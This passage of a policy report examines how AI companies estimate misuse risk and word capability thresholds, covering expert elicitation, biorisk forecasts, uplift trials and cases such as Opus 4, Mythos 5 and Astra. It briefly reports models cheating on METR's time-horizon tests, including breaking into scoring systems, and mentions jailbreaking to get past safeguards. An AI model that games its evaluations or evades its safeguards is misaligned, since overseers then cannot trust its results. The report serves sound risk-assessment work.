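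Suppose an AI model raises the probability for the malware step from 25% to 35%. The expected damage rises to $70 million. If the model also attracts 20% more groups and lets each make 50% more attempts, the expected damage reaches $126 million. Each change is modest, but together they multiply the risk by two and a half. Errors also multiply, so an assessor who sets all six numbers 20% too low gets about a quarter of the true figure.

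The malware figures come from a pilot study with cybersecurity experts, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They showed the experts five of these puzzles in order of difficulty. For each one, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed with its malware if it had a large language model (LLM) that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Starting from 25% without an LLM, the experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

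The experts' answers form a curve that maps test scores to probabilities. Assessors can then test a new model and read its effect off the curve without consulting the experts again. Like a capability threshold, the curve is also set before there is a launch date that could influence the experts' judgments.

Both projects question experts using the IDEA protocol. Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their numbers, and the researchers combine the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts need not agree by the end. In the pilot, the researchers had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

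It isn't obvious how finely to divide a scenario. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates a whole attack draws on implicit knowledge of many routes to success, some of which a list of steps will miss. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also have different attacks in mind, and multiplying their estimates can then produce a number that doesn't correspond to any coherent attack.

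The researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each part of the scenario from the ranges an expert gave, calculates the resulting damage, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's numbers aren't mixed with those of other experts. The output is a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part, which was enough for only one scenario because each expert had to supply about 50 sets of estimates per round. For the other eight, the researchers had LLMs act as experts to estimate uplift, and one human specialist reviewed the answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk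 was greater from attackers with the best AI then available than from attackers without it. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark task got harder. They therefore agreed least about highly capable models, which are the ones most likely to face a contested go/no-go decision. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the humans did, especially at high capability levels, but this is an improvement only if those ranges contain the true values.

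Several simplifications in the method probably make its estimates too low. It treats attack routes that nobody modelled as impossible, and its choice of scenarios favours attacks with precedents. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably understate the total risk when a few extreme events account for much of the harm. They also do not model how easier attacks tend to attract more attackers. Suppose that 100 attempts with a 2% chance of success each and 300 attempts with a 6% chance each are equally likely. The expected number of successes is 10, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance gives only 8.

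The nine-scenario study, however, also makes an assumption that raises its risk estimates, which is that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, as if they had already got past its safeguards. A company deciding on a release needs to know the residual risk, so it must also estimate how often its safeguards would hold.

### Updating the estimate with new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for the same purpose. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. When evidence about one node arrives, an algorithm updates the others. Murray and colleagues also run their simulations through a Bayesian network.

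Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample, sized to reflect the expert's confidence. This lets assessors start with expert opinion and gradually replace it with data. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of AI-written phishing emails at 20%, and the assessors count that opinion as 2 successes in 10 cases. If 16 of 40 emails then succeed in a test, the combined estimate is 18 in 50, or 36%. The choice of 10 is a judgment. If the assessors had counted the opinion as 200 cases, the same test would have moved the estimate only to about 23%.

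A network can have a sensible structure and still give the wrong probabilities. Jackson and colleagues say that general expert agreement isn't enough to validate a network, and they suggest adapting Pitchforth and Mengersen's 2013 validity tests. The most telling test for calibration is predictive validity, which checks whether the network, given only the information available beforehand, would have predicted incidents that later happened. Their examples include an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. A few successful predictions would be encouraging, but they wouldn't establish a frequency. The paper describes the probabilities in a network as "plausible ranges rather than calibrated frequentist probabilities".

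### Asking for the risk of catastrophe directly

Researchers can also skip the scenarios and ask people for the final probability. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

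The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would have to prevent jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. An AI company can build only the first, so it can't use the 0.4% figure to justify a release in a country without the second.

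Anyone who held both median views, 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the virology result, would also have been committed to a view about how soon AI would get there. If q is the chance of AI matching the virologists in time and r is the risk if it doesn't, then:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can be at most 20%. That fits the participants' other answers, because most of them did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. A person with these views should then have moved to 1.5%, or explained why the conditional estimate had been wrong.

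A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't simply make that move. After the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put a similar question to 77 people and again got a median of 0.3% for 2028. The two surveys don't strictly conflict, because the later one used a different panel and a slightly broader event, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, a company could have cited a respectable panel for either 1.5% or 0.3%.

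The median also does not show most of the disagreement. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at or below 0.005% and a quarter put it at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference.

### Checking forecasts that resolve

Assessors make many forecasts that resolve within months, and their calibration on these is much easier to measure. If someone gives 80% ranges for 50 unrelated quantities, about 40 of the ranges should contain the true value. A well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of 30 or fewer ranges containing it. Fifty such forecasts can therefore expose serious overconfidence, while 50 releases without an incident would not rule out a 5% risk per release.

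Benchmark scores are the easiest of these quantities to find. Forecasters have tended to underestimate them, as they did with the virology result. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, come closer to measuring the harm. In 2025, Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three.

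| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time, the forecasters expected too much of AI. Only about five novices succeeded without LLMs and four with them, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. But the 95% range around the LLM group's result is about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%.

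The two kinds of error are in opposite directions, so assessors can't correct their estimates by raising or lowering them all. Results also depend on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little biological training performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they used LLMs. An assessor who treated that result as a measure of laboratory skill would have greatly overestimated how well the novices in Active Site's trial would do, though newer models could narrow the difference.

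Incident counts would test more of the chain from capability to harm. In the invented extortion example, the full model predicted 126 successful attacks a year. Random variation would move the count by about 11 in either direction, so a count of 60 would be strong evidence that something in the model was wrong. Murray and colleagues make the same argument about a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the annual figures show no change. A prediction that AI will help attackers "significantly" can't be tested this way. However, reports of AI incidents are currently too scarce to support much analysis, and a change in the share of victims who report attacks could look like a change in the number of attacks.

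### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to catastrophes

Some forecasting skill seems to be general. Superforecasters are known mainly for their results in geopolitical tournaments, yet they predicted the laboratory trial better than the virologists did. Parry and colleagues warn that this is one noisy result, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If it holds up, it suggests that knowing how often ambitious projects fail can improve a forecast more than knowing laboratory work does.

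The short-range quantities are also inputs to the larger estimate, so someone who is badly wrong about whether novices can grow a virus starts from a bad input. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose with the LLM group's success rate, from 0.3% if 5% succeeded to 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did.

In those same answers, a fivefold rise in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk. The estimate also depends on things the trial didn't measure, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could get the materials and how far the disease would spread. Someone could predict every laboratory result correctly and still misjudge the number of would-be attackers by a factor of 100.

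The best evidence on whether people who predict a trial accurately also estimate outbreak risk accurately is discouraging. Parry and colleagues found that among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. These 15 also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%. If the two kinds of accuracy went together, their estimates should have been closer to each other.

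After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The estimates moved closer together, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, which can make estimates converge even if they don't become more accurate.

A good record on short-range questions also can't show whether a forecaster can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, because most of those questions have answers between 5% and 95%. Testing that would take thousands of questions about very unlikely events. Short-range accuracy is best used to screen out assessors with poor records, since there is good reason to distrust their estimates of catastrophic risk. A good record is only weak evidence for an assessor's claim that the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%.

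### What reviewers can ask for now

Anyone reviewing a release decision can insist that the risk estimate be a range, with an explanation of how the assessors reached it. Assessors who can't support fine distinctions can use broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues describe such a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues.

The assessors should also decide in advance how to combine several opinions into one number. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is about 1.3%. Under a 1% limit, the company could release the model if it used the median but not if it used the average. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which a single extreme answer barely affects. The simulations by Murray and colleagues give each expert equal weight, so the mean of the results reflects the high estimates too. Expected-value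 calculations need an average, provided that the expert who said 5% deserves as much trust as the others. Either choice is defensible if the company makes it before seeing the estimates.

A second estimate is most useful when another team makes it without seeing the first. Having that team write its own scenarios matters as much as having it assign its own probabilities, because two teams that share a list of scenarios will miss the same attacks. If their estimates differ by a factor of 20, the true uncertainty is probably at least that large.

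Reviewers of risk estimates need testing too. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities and their justifications with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to check all 12. He objected to all three false ones. One reviewer and three errors make a small sample, and the test doesn't show whether reviewers would catch subtler mistakes, but a company could easily repeat it with each new assessment.

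Assessors can check whether risk estimates are coherent without any data on outcomes. A more capable model should not receive a lower risk estimate, all else being equal. An annual risk of 0.3% should go with a risk of about 3% over ten years if conditions stay the same. Estimates conditional on a capability should be consistent with the overall estimate, as in the virology example. Murray and colleagues ran such checks on their simulated experts and found that the estimates responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defences. These checks can reveal that at least one estimate in a set is wrong, but they can miss errors that are consistent across the set. For example, an assessor who halved the overall risk and both of the conditional risks would still satisfy the equation above.

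Short-range forecasts can catch some of what coherence checks miss, if assessors record them before the results are known. Before testing a model, a company's assessors could forecast the model's benchmark scores, how many hours outside testers will need to break its safeguards, and how many cases of misuse the company will detect in the first three months after release. Someone outside the team should hold the forecasts and publish how accurate each one was. Parry and colleagues' panel has already made forecasts that researchers could score this way. It forecast a median success rate for novices with LLMs of 7% if someone repeats the laboratory trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a company's forecasts of its own test scores have been too low for several models in a row, a reviewer can correct the next forecast before anyone compares it with a capability threshold.

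## How the wording of a capability threshold changes the decision

Assessors can rarely be certain whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a company has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. The same estimate can lead to opposite decisions depending on how much certainty the company requires.

A company can honestly draw different conclusions from the same risk estimate, depending on how its threshold is worded. Suppose assessors see a 20% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Under a rule-in standard, the company treats the threshold as crossed only when the evidence shows a crossing. If it requires a probability of at least 50%, it reports that the model has not crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, the company treats the threshold as crossed unless it can exclude a crossing. If it requires a probability of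 at most 5% to exclude one, it reports that it cannot rule the capability out.

Let C be the loss from adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and L the loss from leaving them off a model that does. The company should add safeguards once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds C/(C + L). Waiting until that chance exceeds 50% makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A 5% standard fits a company that considers missing safeguards 19 times as bad as unnecessary ones, which is not an extreme view when the harm could be an epidemic.

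The standard also determines whether a weak test can change the release decision. Suppose a test flags 60% of the models that have the ability and 10% of those that lack it. A flag raises the estimated probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 60%, and a pass lowers it to 10%. Under a 50% rule-in standard, a flag blocks release and a pass allows it. Under a 5% rule-out standard, even a pass doesn't allow release, and the test would have to flag more than 81% of capable models for a pass to be enough. A company that runs no test stays at 20%, which allows release under the rule-in standard but not under the rule-out standard.

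Companies have used rule-out standards. In May 2025, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as meeting the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that the model did.

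### Thresholds that describe a complete attack

Many thresholds describe an end state, such as the ability to help someone make and use a weapon from start to finish. Suppose an attack has five steps, and assessors think a model is 80% likely to be good enough at each. If the steps are independent, the chance that the model is good enough at all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

| Chance for each step | Chance for all five | Rule-in at 50% | Rule-out at 5% |
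|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Not crossed | Excluded |
| 60% | 8% | Not crossed | Cannot exclude |
| 80% | 33% | Not crossed | Cannot exclude |
| 90% | 59% | Crossed | Cannot exclude |

The two standards lead to opposite decisions whenever the chance for each step is between about 55% and 87%. Most contested models probably fall in that range.

The 33% also assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. A model that is good at one kind of laboratory advice is probably good at others. If the model would either manage every step or fail every step, the joint chance would be 80%, and the threshold would count as crossed even under the rule-in standard. Anterola and colleagues point out that the estimate can also be too low because an attacker can often complete a step by more than one route, such as synthesising a pathogen or taking it from a natural sample. If two of the five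 steps each had a second independent route that was also 80% likely to work, the joint chance would rise from 33% to 47%.

End-state thresholds also create an uneven burden of proof. No company can ethically test whether its model helps people build and release a biological weapon, so assessors rely on partial evidence about knowledge, planning and individual tasks. They need evidence for nearly the whole chain to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but can deny that it has by citing one step that the model failed or that nobody could test. In the five-step example, at least one step will be missing 67% of the time, even though each step is likely to be present. Assessors acting in good faith can therefore keep judging serious evidence to be suggestive but insufficient.

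That bias comes from combining an end-state threshold with a rule-in standard. Under a rule-out standard, an untested step counts against the company, because the company can't rule out what it hasn't tested.

One remedy is to keep the end-state thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each warning level would concern a bottleneck that assessors can measure, such as how long a team with the model takes to finish a task, or how often a human has to correct the model's advice. Reaching a warning level would trigger safeguards that the company had chosen in advance. Evidence about a single step would then be a reason to add protection, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why. Google's alert thresholds work similarly. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a series of levels that starts with assisted attacks, moves to finding vulnerabilities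 autonomously, and ends with breaking into well-protected targets without help.

Warning levels bring a risk of over-claiming. If the estimates are calibrated, four out of five models with a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold will not have crossed it, so a company that adds safeguards to all of them will usually add ones it didn't need. Safeguards can also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If a company announces a crossing on weak evidence, people may also pay less attention to its next announcement. Warning levels can reduce this problem if the early ones trigger less burdensome measures, but somebody still has to decide how much help at each bottleneck is too much.

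### Opus 4, Mythos 5 and Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These included better protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous exchanges.

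The test results were only part of the reason. Anthropic had already decided after its previous launch to use the stricter safeguards on its next top model, whether or not it had established a need for them, because it wanted practice in running them. It also kept the option of removing them if further testing cleared the model. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list the threshold as "crossed (precautionary)" for Opus 4. Later accounts can easily report a crossing when the company found only that it could not rule one out, so anyone compiling a record of past decisions has to distinguish the two.

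By June 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). It applied both to a model it released in two versions: Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for the public, with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, and Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed it.

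A model met the CB-2 threshold if it could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this a "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against that conclusion came from an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, designed a defence for rice crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. Six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer mattered, and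 the time saved is only the graders' estimate, but the exercise tested almost exactly the substitution for experts that the threshold describes.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It still judged that the model did not meet the threshold, citing the model's weakness at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. When a threshold requires a complete ability, a developer can deny that a model meets it because parts of that ability are missing, however much the model helps with the rest.

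On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it was.

The change followed new test results. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

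End-state wording makes it easy to defend denying that a threshold has been crossed, but an assessor can still declare it crossed, as OpenAI did. The published examples concern a browser and an operating system, whereas the first of the threshold's two alternative conditions refers to flaws of all severities in many critical systems. An assessor who wanted to deny the crossing could have cited that difference.

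| Model | Capability in question | Company's finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help for novices with CBRN weapons | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Known weapons (CB-1) | Hard to judge, treated as crossed | CB-1 safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not crossed, with much less clarity than before | New biology filters in Fable 5, vetted access to Mythos 5 |
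| Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | Pause on some work |
| Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyberattacks | Crossed | Stronger safeguards, limited access to cyber abilities |

Both companies took precautions every time, but the labels still matter, most of all for CB-2. If Anthropic had applied its 2025 test to that threshold, it would have had to show that Mythos 5 was far below it. It could hardly have done so while believing that AI might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, so the same evidence would probably have led to the opposite decision. Because Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, the extra safeguards were voluntary, and outsiders have no declared requirement to check them against.

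### How scoring moves a model across the line

Assessors still have to choose how to score a model against a numerical threshold. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not regard the figures as robust. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it on the first figure and above it on the other two.

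The right way to count cheating depends on the threat. A company that wants to know how much honest work a model can do should count cheating as failure. A company worried about cyberattacks has more reason to treat cheating as evidence of ability, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill the company is testing for. If the threshold doesn't specify how to count cheating, assessors can choose after seeing all three scores.

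The amount of computing allowed in a test matters too. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Models get further when they can use more tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write, and researchers have not found a point where the improvement stops. A model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens might complete it with more. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard that sets the limit at 100 million tokens and would require stronger safeguards for any model that sometimes completes all 32 steps.

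To keep the decision from depending on one lucky run, the rule applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This achieves little, because with the kind of interval chosen, a single success in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Any success therefore triggers the rule, and more runs make a success more likely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 100 runs. Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

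### Vague terms

Other thresholds contain no number. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 4% to 6%. A company whose threshold is "meaningful uplift" could conclude that the model crosses it because the chance rose by 50%, or that it doesn't because the chance rose by only two percentage points. Both conclusions rest on the same estimate and are consistent with the policy.

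Terms like this are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance (the most risk it is willing to accept). Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

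No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI came close to defining the severity by counting harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept, so releases with a 0.01% risk and a 5% risk could both be consistent with its definition. Stelling and colleagues also found no company with a well-defined numerical target for safeguards, such as requiring that attempts to get round a model's restrictions succeed less than 1% of the time.

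Thresholds can be worded more precisely. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself refers to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, but progress has to continue at that pace for "several months", which could mean three or eight.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, so a careful company with a short public policy would score badly, and one that breaks detailed promises would score well. They checked whether each framework contained a threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place. They deliberately compared a young industry with much older ones, and they scored Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite. Two graders could also reasonably differ by a grade on any one criterion. These limits do little to weaken the finding on risk tolerance, because readers can check that none of the frameworks gives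 a probability.

### Marginal-risk baselines

A company that measures marginal risk has to choose a baseline. Suppose the annual chance of some attack would be 1% without AI, is 1.8% with the models already available, and would be 2% after a new release. A company that accepts an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points should hold the model back if its baseline is a world without AI, because the increase is 1 point. It can release the model if its baseline is the models already available, because the increase is only 0.2 points.

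Companies use different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed one, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's policy covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability stops counting once another model has it. Stelling and colleagues also found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let each company take account of other developers' weaker safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, and Anthropic might then lower its requirements.

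A good argument for a moving baseline is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If the attack is already 1.8% likely whatever the company does, holding the model back prevents only 0.2 percentage points of risk. But each release becomes part of the next company's baseline. If five companies in turn each add 0.4 points, all of them stay within the limit of 0.5, but the risk rises by two points. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening of standards. A fixed baseline prevents it, but sometimes means holding back models that would have made little difference.

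A comparison with rivals can also cover only part of the risk. Anthropic did not think a determined state was more likely to steal Mythos 5, or otherwise gain access to its unprotected biological abilities, than it was with other models on the market. That comparison covers the likelihood of access but not what the state would gain from it, and Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk from novel weapons higher for Mythos 5 than for any of its previous models.

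### Thresholds revised or left undefined near a release

Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold shortly before applying it to Mythos 5. In April 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, it acknowledged that many models already met this wording if read literally. Anthropic argued that a literal reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. By June, a model had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts to meet the threshold.

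Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances, which would probably have put the model over the threshold under the April wording but did not under the June wording. This fits the definition of a shifted threshold, although the shift may have been an honest correction. Anthropic gave its reason publicly before the release, and a threshold that many existing models already exceed does little to identify a dangerous new one. The June wording is also broader in one respect, since it no longer requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Still, Anthropic changed the wording after its own models had begun to meet it, and the change made it easier to deny that a model had crossed the threshold.

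Revisions can also make a threshold easier to meet. Anthropic rewrote a threshold for AI systems that might act against their makers' intentions in high-stakes settings, and it believes several of its past models would meet the new version.

In September 2023, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to defining ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time its models reached ASL-3. This led to an earlier dispute. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company was using ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date because an October 2024 revision had changed the levels into sets of safety measures and no longer required the company to define the next one in advance. It later added that its current policy did include the capability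 thresholds for ASL-4.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic dropped the promise seven months before the release, so the results for Opus 4 are unlikely to have prompted the change. It also discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, but left it out of the main list of revisions. The original commitment had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and Obsolete found no such tests in the new policy. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the version in force when Opus 4 came out, found no targets for security or deployment at ASL-4 either. Anthropic could say it had ruled out a need for ASL-4, but outsiders couldn't tell from its policy what test result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

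xAI's case is harder to defend on timing. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework appeared in August without them. A draft isn't a commitment, and xAI may have had other reasons, but a reader of the final version alone would never know that the model had exceeded anything.

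A company may also have no threshold for a given risk. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on the 32-step network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classed the model as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered no requirement under Anthropic's policy. An earlier version of the policy had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but postponed choosing a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite removed the category. Anthropic clearly takes the risk seriously, since it has restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners and blocked cyberattack requests in Fable 5, but it has no declared cyber threshold that a release could violate.

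### Turning the wording into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to make the companies' thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, as Murray and colleagues do. They calculate this with and without AI, add up the differences across all kinds of attack, and multiply the total by an exposure factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if the company publishes the model's files, since users could then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

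The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By this calculation, a public model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. California law uses $1 billion in damage to define a catastrophe. To bring the added damage below that amount, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with a public release.

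The $500 billion figure and the test results on the network attack come from other researchers. Most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions, including how the total divides among ten kinds of attack, how much AI adds to each, and how far each type of release limits exposure. The paper also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, against which the paper predicts defensive AI will work best.

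Their conclusion about public release is more robust than their dollar estimate. Excluding the common crimes still leaves $18 billion of added harm, and using the lowest estimate of total cybercrime leaves about $14 billion. With the central estimate of total cybercrime, the added harm falls below $1 billion only if such a model adds less than 0.2% to the cost of cybercrime, and they assume nearly 14%. But the comparison with California law is loose, as they acknowledge, because the law refers to a single incident and their total includes many small ones. Their conclusion about restricted access changes with the inputs, and it is the more useful one for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been limiting access to their models' strongest cyber abilities.

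For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on speed instead of harm. A model meets it if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They find this threshold compatible with the wording of all three leading companies, though for Google this is partly because it never defined "substantially accelerating".

The paper does not set a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate any of the three terms, and no available test combines coverage of the whole process, room for better models to score higher, and independent validation. The paper describes only what a future rule might look like. Simulations based on expert estimates would produce a range of figures for how much a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and the rule would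 apply if the 90th percentile exceeded a limit such as two. Read literally, that rule would require a company to act once one simulation in ten showed the chance more than doubling, which is a rule-out standard of 10%. If the rule used the 10th percentile instead, the company could wait until nine simulations in ten showed this.

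## How company incentives change the decision

A company that releases a frontier model collects much of the gain if things go well but bears only part of the damage if they go badly. Even an honest executive who releases a model only when its risk is below B/(B + H) will therefore accept more risk than the public would, if B and H are the company's own benefit and harm.

### Private limits and social limits

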